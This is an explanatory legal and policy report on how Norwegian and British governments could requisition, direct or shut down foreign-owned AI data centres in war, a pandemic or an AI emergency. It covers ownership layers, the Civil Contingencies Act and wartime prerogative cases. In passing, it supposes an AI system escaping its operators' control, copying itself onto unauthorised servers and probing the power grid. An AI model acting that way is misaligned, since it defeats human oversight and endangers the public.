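# Emergency requisition and seizure of AI computing assets by allied host governments

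## What requisition means and what there is to take in an AI data centre

Requisition is a government's compulsory taking or use of private property or services for a public need, usually temporary and usually paid for. Governments have long used it in wartime to get ships, horses, vehicles and buildings, and many have laws that also allow it in civil emergencies. Data centres used to train and run AI models are a newer possible target. Many are outside the country where the model's developer has its headquarters, so a government in a crisis might want to requisition machines on its own soil that belong wholly or partly to companies from an allied country.

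Suppose a US company has built an AI model that runs on several thousand chips in a data centre in northern Norway or north-east England. In a crisis, the Norwegian or British government decides that it needs those machines, either to do its own work on them or to stop the work they are doing. Norway or Britain is then the host state, the country where the data centre is located. The United States is the home state, the country where the company that owns the model or the hardware is based. The two governments are allies and may well agree about the crisis itself.

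"The machines" and "taking" are both loose terms. "The machines" covers a building, an electricity supply, chips, software, model weights, secret keys and the few people who know how to keep it all running, and one company rarely owns all of it.

### Five acts that people confuse

Requisition gives the government possession or use of property for as long as the emergency lasts, while the owner keeps title. The government then returns the property and normally pays for the time it was used or held. Governments can also requisition services, in which case the company's staff keep operating the machines but run the government's jobs.

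Confiscation is compulsory taking with no promise of return or payment. States have mostly reserved it for enemy property, contraband and the proceeds of crime, and an American cloud company's property in Norway does not fall into any of these categories.

Nationalisation transfers ownership to the state with no date for returning it, usually through a special Act and with compensation for shareholders. It usually applies to a company, so a government that nationalised the local subsidiary of a foreign AI company would acquire what the subsidiary owned, but nothing the parent held in its own name abroad.

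A direction is a binding order to an owner or operator about what to do with property it keeps. A minister might direct an operator to run a hospital's work first, keep a site open, or stop serving a particular customer. This is much easier than requisition because the government doesn't have to occupy the site or learn to run the system, but it works only as far as the operator is able and willing to obey.

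A shutdown power lets a government have a data centre or AI system switched off without taking it over. The government will often direct the operator to do this, but it might instead order the grid company to cut off the electricity, in which case the AI company receives no order. Either way, the government gains no computing capacity it can use, so a shutdown power would not help a health ministry that is short of computers.

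"Seizure" and "commandeering" are everyday words for a government taking control of something. Neither word indicates whether the owner will get it back or be compensated.

Requisitioning a service is hard to distinguish from directing a company. An order to run the government's calculations first, at the usual price, could be classed as either. The classification still matters legally because each kind of power has its own conditions and payment rules.

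### The layers of a data centre and who owns them

*Datasenternæringen i Norge* (2026), by the independent Norwegian social research foundation Fafo, describes a data centre as a stack of five layers with different suppliers. Its mapping covers Norway, but the same division of labour exists in Britain. The table below starts from these layers and separates out model weights, encryption keys and staff, because a government could hold any one of them without the others.

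| Layer | What it consists of | Who commonly owns or supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | A site with planning permission, a link to the grid and a contracted amount of power | Landowners, site developers, the grid company |
| Building | Data halls and support areas | Property developers or the data centre operator |
| Internal power, cooling and fibre | Backup supply, cooling plant, network lines into the site | The operator, with technical contractors |
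| Servers and AI chips | The equipment that stores data and does the calculations | The operator's customers, or the operator |
| Computing service | Cloud platforms and models that users reach over a network | Often a global technology company |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training | The model's developer |
| Encryption keys | Secret values that turn stored or transmitted data back into usable form | The developer, the cloud company or its customer |
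| Staff labour | Technicians on site, and engineers who may work in another country | The operator, maintenance contractors, the cloud company |

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to train or run models, and the word covers both the hardware and the service of using it. A cluster is many AI chips linked so that they work as one machine. The control plane is the software and accounts that decide who may run what on a cluster, and a company often operates it from another country. Anyone who can read a model's weights and has suitable chips can run the model, so a copy of the weights is valuable in itself. Whether the law treats weights as property that a government can requisition is a harder question. The weights of an open-weight model are not secret, because its developer has already published them for anyone to download.

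According to Fafo, Norway's Electronic Communications Act defines a data centre service as housing, connecting and running IT equipment, together with physical security, power and cooling. The definition excludes cloud services and software that run on the equipment, which the data centre operator does not necessarily provide. An order addressed to "the data centre operator" might therefore go to a firm that controls physical access and cooling but not the computing.

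Staff are easy to overlook because data centres employ so few. Norway's whole industry directly employed 677 people in 2024, according to Statistics Norway figures cited in *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (NHH, 2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics. *Data centres* (Clark, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, with room for up to ten data centres, should create 400 permanent jobs on site. Operators also often contract out maintenance. A government that took a site and lost the goodwill of a few dozen technicians would struggle to replace them.

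### One site, many owners

Nscale, a London company that rents out AI chips, is building a campus at Kvandal near Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic. The campus's ownership has changed more than once, and the main buildings are not yet finished. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described the first plan, in which Nscale and the Norwegian conglomerate Aker would each own half of a joint venture, the site would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and OpenAI would be an early customer. Two months after the announcement, Aker agreed to put $285 million in cash and land into Nscale itself for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026) reported that Nscale has since absorbed the joint venture and will manage the site alone.

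OpenAI never concluded a deal for the site. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft is renting 30,000 more Nvidia chips there from Nscale, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. The rental begins in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Some Norwegian coverage is out of date. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still named OpenAI as the customer in September. Bloomberg's account looks more reliable because it is based on Nscale's own statement about Microsoft.

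The site also has an operating company and lenders. Nscale set up the operating company, Nordscale Operations, and owns 51% of it; Nordkraft, a power company in northern Norway, owns the other 49%. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes the debt as a $790 million senior secured loan for a 108-megawatt facility. "Senior secured" means that the lenders have a first claim on the pledged assets if the borrower fails to pay. The Energy Mag names the lenders as four banks from four countries (ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB) and Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export credit agency.

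If Norway requisitioned the Narvik chips in 2028, it would be taking them from a British company. Microsoft, the American company on the project, would lose the use of machines it had rented, and any developer whose model Microsoft ran there would lose a service. Norway would also be interfering with the collateral for a loan that one of its own agencies had helped to make. Microsoft's position as a tenant rather than the owner matters for compensation, because tenants and owners lose different things.

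Google's centre at Skien, in southern Norway, is a simpler case. It is what Fafo calls a hyperscale centre, where a global technology company owns or leases the entire capacity, mainly for its own services. One corporate group then controls nearly every layer above the grid connection, so the host government has one counterparty. In a co-location centre, the operator owns the building, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own servers. An order for the building would not by itself cover the chips.

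The home state need not be an ally, either. Nscale is developing its Glomfjord site, also in northern Norway, for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026), which draws on Nscale's stock market filing. TikTok is also the named customer at Green Mountain's Hamar centre, one of the three largest in Norway. A Norwegian government might feel freer to act against a Chinese company than an American one, but the buildings, and possibly the chips, could still belong to an owner from a friendly state.

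### How much foreign-owned capacity there is

Foreign companies own more than 90% of Norway's data centre capacity, according to a figure that NHH attributes to the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body. *Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that the industry association objected in September 2026 that the Board had released a summary of its work without the full figures behind it. But a separate analysis by the consultancy Menon Economics for the Norwegian government tied 94% of the value the industry created in 2025 to foreign owners, according to Digi.no's *Rapport* (2026). Value created is a different measure from capacity, but the two figures together make it hard to doubt that the industry is mostly foreign-owned.

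AI computing accounts for much less of that capacity than the headline totals suggest. By Fafo's count, Norwegian sites with more than 5 megawatts each had just under 800 megawatts connected to the grid at the end of June 2026, with another 3,796 megawatts reserved. Narvik had 5 megawatts connected and 230 reserved. Cryptocurrency mining used about 1.5 of the 3.3 terawatt-hours that Norwegian data centres consumed in 2025, according to a study by two state regulators cited by Sævold (2026) in *Nkom-rapport*. That leaves 1.8 terawatt-hours, a steady draw of roughly 200 megawatts, for AI and all other computing. The Tydal centre, the largest by connected power and run by a company headquartered in Singapore, was among the biggest miners in 2025 but has since stopped mining.

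Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, and the government estimates it will need around 6 by 2030, according to Clark. The evidence on who owns this capacity is weaker than for Norway. Alexander (2026) mapped the sector in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and concluded that American technology giants are taking it over and that much of today's capacity is unused.

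Two prominent British projects with American customers also stalled in 2026. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April, citing regulation and energy costs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that the project was to have up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. In October Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre after several delays, according to Røise's *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (2026). Worldwide, Nscale had about 25,000 chips active at the end of August, out of 461,000 active or under contract, according to EconoTimes' account of its filing. A host government would find far less to take today than the press releases suggest, though it would find a good deal more in a year or two.

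### War, pandemic and AI emergency

War here means an armed attack on the host state or on an ally it has promised to defend, and the period of rising tension beforehand, when governments start to mobilise. The host would want compute, possibly for years, for intelligence, planning, cyber defence and weapons work. It would also want to keep an enemy from using or destroying that compute.

In a pandemic, the government would want computing time to model the spread of the disease, search for drugs and vaccines, or keep hospitals and public services running. The threat is unrelated to the data centre or its owner. The government has weeks or months to arrange access, and buying computing time under an ordinary contract is a serious alternative to compulsion.

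An AI emergency is a crisis that an AI system causes or makes worse, such as a large AI-driven cyberattack or a system that escapes its operators' control. It differs from other emergencies because the machines themselves may be the danger. The government might want to shut down one cluster within hours while using another to defend its networks. It might also want to examine the model to find out what the system has been doing. It may be unable to rely on the operator's control plane if the AI system or an attacker has compromised it.

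### Six questions for every law

Emergency laws differ widely in age, wording and purpose, and their titles are a poor guide to how they would affect a cluster. The same six questions apply to each law.

1. What triggers the power? Some laws need a war or a formal declaration, while others need only a threat. The answer decides whether a government can act before the damage is done.
2. Who decides? It could be the whole cabinet, one minister, a military commander or a local official.
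3. What does it reach? A power over "goods" or "premises" may cover chips and halls and miss a computing service that someone runs from abroad, or a file of weights.
4. How long does it last? Thirty days might be plenty for stopping a cyberattack and useless for training a model.
5. Who reviews it? Parliament may have to approve the measure, and a court may be able to suspend it or may only hear the owner afterwards.
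6. Who pays, and how much? A fair rent for the hardware is one sum. The profit that the chip owner, its tenant and the tenant's customers all lost is a very different one.

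## British emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is Britain's general-purpose emergency power. It lets ministers make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament votes on them. These regulations can provide for requisition, and Part 2 has no exemption for foreign owners, so they could cover an American company's chips in north-east England just as they could a British company's warehouse. No government has yet used Part 2, so no court has reviewed regulations made under it.

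### What counts as an emergency

Section 19 covers threats of serious damage to human welfare, threats of serious damage to the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. A threat to human welfare counts only if the event or situation involves, causes or may cause at least one of these harms:

- deaths, injuries or illness
- people losing their homes, or damage to property
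- interruptions to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- interruptions to communications, transport or health services

A pandemic easily meets the Act's definition of an emergency, since it causes illness and death and disrupts health services. The definition lists war separately, and "war" includes armed conflict. The event can happen abroad, so an attack on Norway or Estonia could qualify if it seriously threatened British security. Rising tension fits the definition less easily, because ministers would have to argue that war was about to occur.

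In practice, Part 2 might be used only in the first days of a war. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that Parliament traditionally passes a separate Act with wartime powers once a conflict arrives (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

The list of harms covers effects regardless of their cause, so it includes those caused by AI even though it doesn't mention computers, data or AI. An AI-driven cyberattack would disrupt a supply of money if it stopped card payments, a supply of energy if it hit the grid, and communication if it hit phone networks. Once any such disruption had begun on a serious scale, ministers would have little trouble showing that there was an emergency.

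The Act is less clear about harm that is only feared. Ministers can act when an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", and section 19 defines an emergency as a situation that *threatens* damage. The damage itself can therefore be further off, as long as the threatening situation exists or is close.

If an AI system had copied itself onto servers that its developer doesn't control, and investigators found that it had been probing the electricity network, ministers could reasonably claim that an emergency was already occurring. Even without a power cut, the situation would exist and may cause a harm listed in the Act. The case would be much weaker if the model were still on the developer's own servers and safety tests showed that it could take down the grid if told to, because the threat would depend on an instruction that nobody had given. A forecast that next year's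 models will be dangerous almost certainly wouldn't qualify, and Parliament would have time to pass an ordinary law.

Some AI harms don't fit the list well at any stage. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, for example, the theft alone would disrupt nothing. The government can extend the list by order if both Houses approve a draft first, but only by adding the disruption of a particular supply, system, facility or service. Ministers could therefore add cloud computing but not "loss of control over an AI system".

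### Who decides, and on what conditions

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal decision on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations instead. A delay is serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct the response. One minister could therefore make regulations overnight to deal with a spreading cyberattack, but would struggle to justify skipping the Order in Council for a pandemic that had been building for weeks.

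The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a consultation paper, describes the conditions for making regulations as a "triple lock". There must be an emergency, the new provisions must be necessary and urgent, and they must be appropriate and proportionate. Whoever makes the regulations must declare at the start of the document that the regulations meet these tests and are compatible with human rights.

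Necessity is probably the hardest test for a government that wants compute. A health ministry would struggle to justify requisitioning chips that it could rent at the market price. It would have to show, for example, that the capacity was sold out or that the owner had refused to rent it.

Ministers also have to consider the powers they already hold. Under section 21, regulations that duplicate an existing power still count as necessary if using that power, or even checking whether it applies, would risk serious delay, or if the power might not be effective enough. These exceptions are generous, but if Parliament enacted one of the proposed powers to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, a minister would still have to rely on an exception to use Part 2 for the same purpose.

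### What the regulations can reach

Emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could do, as long as the person making them is satisfied that it is an appropriate response to the emergency. Section 22 gives examples, several of which could apply to a data centre.

A government could take the chips under the express power to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", or destroy the cluster under a matching power, also with or without compensation. It could have the machines switched off by prohibiting a specified activity or by giving a minister the power to issue directions, which can be oral. It could obtain computing time by requiring the operator to perform a function, whether or not the regulations provided for payment.

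That last power would cover computing time even if a court decided that a service isn't "property". The list in section 22 only gives examples, so regulations could cover computing time even if nothing on the list did. Regulations can also disapply or modify other laws. Ministers could, for instance, suspend a data protection rule that kept health researchers off the system.

Parliament's main limits on emergency regulations are in section 23. The effect of each provision must be in due proportion to the part of the emergency it addresses. Regulations can't conscript anyone into military service, amend the Human Rights Act or ban strikes. Ministers therefore could not use Part 2 to forbid a strike by a site's few dozen technicians.

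The penalties are light because regulations can create only minor offences, tried in a magistrates' court (or before a sheriff in Scotland) and punishable by at most three months in prison or a fine at level 5 on the standard scale. Prosecutors could apply these penalties much more easily to a site manager in Northumberland than to an engineer in Seattle who runs the cluster remotely. Part 2 gives the government strong power over people and machines in Britain but little over a control plane in another country.

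### A fifth of a data centre for vaccine research

Suppose a new virus is spreading in early 2027 and Britain's large clusters are fully booked. An American cloud company with 10,000 chips at a data centre in north-east England declines to displace its customers. The government decides to require the company to give vaccine researchers a fifth of the site's chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the site produces 240,000 a day and the researchers would get 48,000.

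The regulations would have to specify what "a fifth" of a 10,000-chip cluster means. It could mean 2,000 chips around the clock, which suits thousands of small simulations, or the whole cluster for 4.8 hours a day, which suits one very large calculation but interrupts every other customer daily. The duty must also fall on whichever company controls the computing, which in a co-location centre is not the building's owner.

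| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The King makes the regulations by Order in Council, and they take effect at once. They name the region they cover and require a minister to appoint a coordinator for it. |
| Tuesday 2 March | A minister lays the regulations before Parliament, which starts a seven-day clock. |
| Monday 8 March | This is the last day for both Houses to vote in favour. If either has not, the duty ends tonight, and the researchers have had at most 384,000 chip-hours. |
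| Tuesday 30 March | The regulations lapse at the end of their thirtieth day, after at most 1.44 million chip-hours. To avoid a gap, the King makes a new set today, with a fresh declaration that it meets the conditions. |
| Saturday 3 April | If either House is on an Easter break that would last beyond today, its Speaker must have arranged for it to meet by now. Both Houses must approve the new set within seven days of a minister laying it. |
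| Wednesday 28 April | The second set lapses. |

Parliament can also amend or cancel the regulations at any point, but only if both Houses agree. There is no limit on renewals, but keeping the duty in place for a year would take 13 sets of regulations, each requiring a vote in each House. Each set would need a declaration that the need was urgent, which would become less convincing over time. By the third or fourth set, opponents would ask why ministers had not introduced an ordinary Bill.

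When the regulations lapse, that doesn't undo what the government has already done under them. This is harmless in the vaccine example, because the researchers keep their results. It could be much more serious in an AI emergency, where officials might have copied a model's weights or wrecked a cluster in the first week, before losing the vote on the eighth day.

### Why ministers have never used Part 2

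The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that ministers had never used these powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which clearly met the statutory definition of an emergency, ministers relied instead on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and on the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed for the purpose.

The Cabinet Office says governments prefer sector-specific laws because Parliament has already examined whether those laws are proportionate, and the people who have to use or obey them are familiar with them. The necessity test in section 21 also gives ministers less reason to use Part 2 if the 1984 Act would be enough.

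The 1984 Act was also more convenient for ministers. Its urgent procedure let them bring regulations into force up to 28 days before Parliament voted on them. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act would have required a vote within seven days of laying and a new set of regulations every 30 days. The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers (2025), a group of mainly lawyers and academics, concluded that reliance on the urgent procedure significantly impeded parliamentary scrutiny.

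The legal blog obiterj (2025) notes that Parliament did not meet for part of the early pandemic, and that ministers kept using the 1984 power after Parliament could meet again. The 2004 Act would have required Parliament to meet. Lighter scrutiny was plausibly part of the 1984 power's appeal, though the Cabinet Office does not give it as a reason.

The government's response to Covid is a weaker guide to what it would do about compute. Ministers could already restrict people's activities during an outbreak under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. That Act is a much less obvious basis for taking part of a computing cluster, so ministers would have a stronger case for using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act to obtain compute than to close pubs.

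### What official reviews have concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) recommended that the government review whether Part 2 could serve as a temporary framework at the start of a future emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law. It wanted the review to consider changing the triple lock or the time limits to suit pandemics. The government agreed in March 2026 to examine this in a review due by March 2027. In its consultation for that review, which closed in October, the Cabinet Office asked whether the triple lock was still appropriate, but still described emergency regulations as a last resort that planners at any level should not assume they will have.

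The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers rejected the idea that the 2004 Act would generally be suitable for public health emergencies. It argued that the main legal basis should be a framework that Parliament designs and passes in calmer times. The Inquiry was more favourable to the Act, but it was considering a bridge for the early stages of an emergency, and a country could have both.

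The broadest criticism came in *Are we ready?*, which the House of Lords National Resilience Committee published in November 2026. The committee found the UK underprepared and wrote that legislation and regulations "also need updating". It criticised resilience plans for being largely designed for one crisis at a time, when real crises overlap and trigger each other. The definition of an emergency in section 19 covers overlapping crises better than the plans do, because an AI-driven attack that hit power, payments and hospitals together could be a single emergency, addressed by one set of regulations.

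The committee also found that businesses "sit on the fringes" of resilience planning. Its recommendations, as summarised in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), include statutory duties for businesses essential to national resilience and regular stress tests across sectors. For data centres, these measures might achieve more than any amendment to Part 2, because an operator that had rehearsed handing over a fifth of its cluster could probably do it far faster than one that had not.

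Hargreaves told the same committee in July that officials were examining two possible gaps. One is that the government regulates much of the country's critical infrastructure but not all of it. The other is that companies may make decisions that are sensible for the business but could lead to an emergency for everyone else, which he compared to pollution. A developer that released a dangerous model would fit that description. Part 2 is little help with such decisions, because ministers can't use it until an emergency is at least imminent.

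### Too broad, or too constrained?

The powers raise concerns about breadth partly because a minister need only be "satisfied" that a measure is appropriate and proportionate. On that basis, a minister could order the seizure of a foreign company's chips, without compensation, about a week before any parliamentary vote. If Parliament then let the regulations lapse, Part 2 would not prevent the minister from making new ones. A minister can also waive the duty to consult the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments if the matter is urgent.

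Defenders of the Act can reply that judges would have the final say, because emergency regulations count as secondary legislation for human rights purposes and courts can strike them down. Ministers making the regulations must also have regard to the importance of keeping Parliament and the higher courts able to hear challenges. A government would have trouble justifying the confiscation of chips for vaccine research as proportionate if it could have rented them. But if the army had already destroyed an owner's cluster, a favourable judgment six months later could provide only money.

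The opposite complaint is that Part 2 is too slow and too limited. Regulations that expire after 30 days are a poor basis for running a war, and either House, including the unelected Lords, can end them by not approving them. Planners should not assume they will have the powers, so nobody has much reason to prepare operators to comply with the regulations.

Both complaints are fair, but they apply to different situations. The danger of overreach is greatest in an AI emergency, when officials might do something irreversible within hours. The time limits would matter most in a pandemic or a war, when the government wants a steady supply of compute for months. The government could still get that supply, but the limits would make doing so awkward enough that ministers would soon want a dedicated Act.

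The law is also unlikely to be the main cause of delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that in March 2020 the government had no established structure for making decisions in a prolonged crisis. The government set up four ministerial groups with overlapping responsibilities, and a review in May concluded that it should replace them. An AI emergency could involve the departments for technology, defence, energy and health at once. Finding out which company controls the chips could take a day, even if a minister had the legal power to act within an hour.

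## British wartime requisition, the royal prerogative and the planned Defence Readiness Bill

Emergency regulations that lapse after 30 days would be awkward to rely on in a long war. In 1939 Britain had a separate wartime Act, since expired, which ministers used for six years to take land, ships, factories and occasionally whole companies. A British government facing war today would have some statutes for particular industries and the royal prerogative, the powers it holds under common law without an Act of Parliament. It might also have powers from a Defence Readiness Bill, which ministers promised in 2025 but left out of their programme for the current session of Parliament.

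### How Britain requisitioned in the Second World War

Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war. The Act let the government make Defence Regulations by Order in Council, including regulations for taking possession or control of "any property or undertaking" (an undertaking is a business as a going concern). *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026), a University of Exeter paper, reports that ministers had made 377 of these regulations by the end of the war. Their subjects ranged from Northern Irish bacon prices to the death penalty for looting.

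Four of the general regulations are the closest to what a government might want from a data centre.

| Regulation | What ministers could do | Nearest modern equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Take possession of land and buildings | The site and data halls |
| 53 | Requisition movable property, including ships and vehicles | Servers and chips |
| 55 | Regulate an industry and put a controller over a business | Deciding whose work a cluster runs |
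| 78 | Take over a company's shares | Acquiring the operator's local subsidiary |

The British government could requisition property in wartime with very little procedure. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company complained that a civil servant had requisitioned its factory by letter and that no minister had personally considered the case. The Court of Appeal held that officials could decide on a minister's behalf, and it declined to review whether the government needed the factory.

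Under Regulation 55, the owners kept the business but had to follow the controller's orders. Regulation 78 let the government take ownership, as it did in 1943 with Short Brothers, which built bombers and flying boats. When shareholders disputed the price, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each could claim only the market value of their own shares, not a proportion of what the whole company would be worth to a buyer who wanted control.

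At the peak in 1944, the armed forces could use more than 11 million acres, about a fifth of the United Kingdom, though they held only training rights over much of it. The government also took control of the main railways in September 1939 and requisitioned most of the ocean-going merchant fleet. In May 1940, a second Act allowed regulations requiring people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the government's disposal. Such power over people could matter as much as power over the chips if a government requisitioned an AI cluster.

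The government also planned how to use its powers. Every department kept detailed manuals for the transition to war, known together as the War Book. Mason quotes Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant, who concluded afterwards that one of the War Book's founding assumptions was wrong, because people with no previous experience of it could not simply pick it up and operate it. Britain stopped maintaining the War Book in 2004, and the head of the armed forces confirmed in April 2026 that officials were writing a new one.

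### What is left on the statute book

The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act expired in February 1946. Parliament kept some of the regulations in force to deal with post-war shortages and housing, then repealed most of what remained through Acts of 1959 and 1964. Ministers can't revive Regulation 53 by Order in Council, because the Act that authorised it is no longer in force. The Army Act 1955 gave the army a separate power to requisition vehicles in an emergency, but Parliament repealed that Act when it rewrote military law in 2006.

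Lieutenant General Paul Griffiths, who commands the armed forces' homeland operations, told the Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that legislation was needed "to do the things that we used to be able to do".

Several narrower powers remain in force. Section 118 of the Railways Act 1993 lets ministers direct railway operators in actual or imminent hostilities, "severe international tension" or a great national emergency. Section 62 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 lets them take possession of aerodromes, aircraft, and machinery and plant on the site in war or a great national emergency. The Defence Act 1842 still provides for compulsory acquisition of land. None of these covers a data centre's computing assets, but the railway power is a useful precedent because ministers can use it well short of war.

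The Compensation (Defence) Act 1939, passed on 1 September, is also still on the statute book. It set a rent for land, a hire charge for ships and vehicles, and a price for goods based on what the owner could have sold them for just before the requisition. Owners could not charge for any rise in value caused by the emergency. If a crisis doubled the price of AI chips, an owner compensated on these terms would get the old price. However, it is doubtful whether the Act would apply to a new requisition, because its opening section ties payment to the emergency for which Parliament passed it.

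### The hotel and the oil refineries

Two House of Lords cases set out most of what lawyers know about taking property under the prerogative.

In 1916 the War Office wanted De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London as offices for the Royal Flying Corps. Negotiations over rent failed, so the army took possession under wartime regulations. It told the hotel company that it could apply to a commission for an ex gratia payment, which the government makes without owing it. The company left under protest and sued. The government argued that the Crown could take a subject's land in wartime under the royal prerogative and owed nothing for it.

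The hotel company won in *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920). The Defence Act 1842 already gave the government power to take land for defence and required it to pay. The judges reasoned that once Parliament has legislated for something the Crown could do under the prerogative, the Crown must use the statute and obey its conditions. Otherwise ministers could escape any condition by claiming to use the older power. The prerogative is in abeyance while the statute is in force.

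In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (decided in 1964, reported in 1965), the House of Lords considered who should bear the cost of oil installations that British forces blew up in Burma in 1942 so that the advancing Japanese army couldn't use them. No statute covered the demolition, but everyone accepted that it was lawful under the prerogative.

The Lords held by three to two that the government had to compensate the oil company. The majority found no good authority for a right to take or destroy property without payment, and thought that the whole community should bear the cost of something done for its benefit. They made an exception for damage during fighting. The dissenting judges thought the demolition was too close to battle damage to be treated differently, since the company would have lost its installations to the enemy anyway.

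Parliament reversed the result with the War Damage Act 1965. Nobody can now claim compensation at common law for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war in which the Sovereign is engaged, or in contemplation of one. The Act also applied to past events, so the oil companies lost the claim they had just won.

The 1965 Act doesn't remove every claim, though. If the army destroyed an American company's cluster in Northumberland to keep it from an invading enemy, the company would have no common-law claim. If the army instead used the chips for six months under the prerogative, the Act would not bar a claim for that use, because it covers only damage and destruction. The Act would also not apply if the army destroyed the cluster to stop a runaway AI system when there was no war. *Burmah Oil* would then still apply, provided that the prerogative allowed the destruction.

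### Ships for the Falklands

The best modern example of the prerogative's use is from the Falklands War. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and two days later the Queen made the Requisitioning of Ships Order under the prerogative. It let ministers requisition any British ship "and anything on board", wherever the ship was. Around 50 merchant ships supported the campaign, some requisitioned and others chartered under ordinary contracts. They included the liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2*. Argentine missiles hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, killing twelve people and destroying most of the helicopters it carried.

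The Order entitled owners to payment for the use of their ships and to compensation for loss or damage. If no Act set the amount, the owner and the government would agree on it or go to arbitration. The drafters therefore didn't have to settle whether the 1939 compensation rules still applied.

The requisitions worked quickly partly because ships are easy to requisition. A ship has a nationality, which chips lack, and a master and crew who know how to run it. The crews were also largely willing to go. The government could also charter foreign ships on the open market, and even in wartime it used contracts where it could.

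### Could the prerogative reach a cluster?

No court has considered whether the prerogative covers computers. Supporters of a broad reading could cite the *Case of Saltpetre* (1606), in which the judges allowed the King's men to dig on private land for saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder. Computing power is arguably also a scarce input to the weapons of its day. *Burmah Oil* shows that the prerogative can extend to modern industrial plant on land, at least when the army is destroying it.

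Lord Justice Diplock's remark in *BBC v Johns* (1964) that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" to broaden the royal prerogative may not settle whether ministers can use it to requisition AI computing assets. Courts distinguish between creating a new power and applying an old one to new things, and requisitioning chips for the army looks more like applying an old one. Requisitioning a computing service looks much less like that, since ministers would be ordering a company to work for them.

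The government could probably requisition foreign-owned assets, but foreign ownership wouldn't deprive the owner of a remedy. In *Johnstone v Pedlar* (1921), the government tried to keep money that police in Dublin had taken from an American citizen, arguing that the seizure was an "act of state" that courts couldn't question. The House of Lords rejected this defence because he was a citizen of a friendly country and was within the King's territory. An American cloud company with chips in England could rely on the same principle.

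The prerogative also has a serious practical weakness, because the Crown has been unable to create new criminal offences without Parliament since the *Case of Proclamations* (1610). Soldiers might lawfully remove the servers, but an engineer who refused to disclose a password would not commit an offence merely by disobeying the prerogative order. An Act or emergency regulations could at least penalise that refusal.

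The strength of the case for requisitioning hardware under the prerogative depends on the emergency. The case is respectable in a war but very weak in a pandemic, because the power is for the defence of the realm, not for problems such as a vaccine shortage. An AI emergency would fit most easily if a hostile state were behind it. If a system had simply escaped its operators' control, the government might cite the Northumbria Police Authority case of 1988, in which the Court of Appeal recognised a prerogative power to keep the peace. But that case was about supplying plastic bullets and CS gas to police forces, and using it to justify seizing a data centre would be a considerable stretch.

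### Has the Civil Contingencies Act replaced it?

Even in a war, *De Keyser* is a further obstacle to requisition under the prerogative. It bars ministers from using the prerogative where a statute covers the same matter, and Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act expressly covers requisition. The Act's votes and time limits would do little to constrain ministers if they could requisition the same chips under the prerogative.

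One of a government lawyer's two main replies would be that Part 2 only lets ministers make regulations, so there may be no statutory requisition power to conflict with the prerogative until they do. This argument is clever but unattractive, because it would let ministers preserve the prerogative by not making regulations. In the Fire Brigades Union case of 1995, the House of Lords stopped the Home Secretary from using the prerogative to introduce a compensation scheme at odds with one that Parliament had enacted, even though the statutory scheme was not yet in force.

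The other reply relies on the wording of section 22, under which regulations can do anything the prerogative could do. Mason reads the 2004 Act as recognising that the prerogative continues to exist, and suggests that ministers use it "when all else fails". He acknowledges that nobody has tested it in this form since the Human Rights Act. But section 22 doesn't show that the prerogative remains available for the same requisitions as Part 2. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 stated that its powers were in addition to the prerogative, and the 2004 Act has no equivalent clause.

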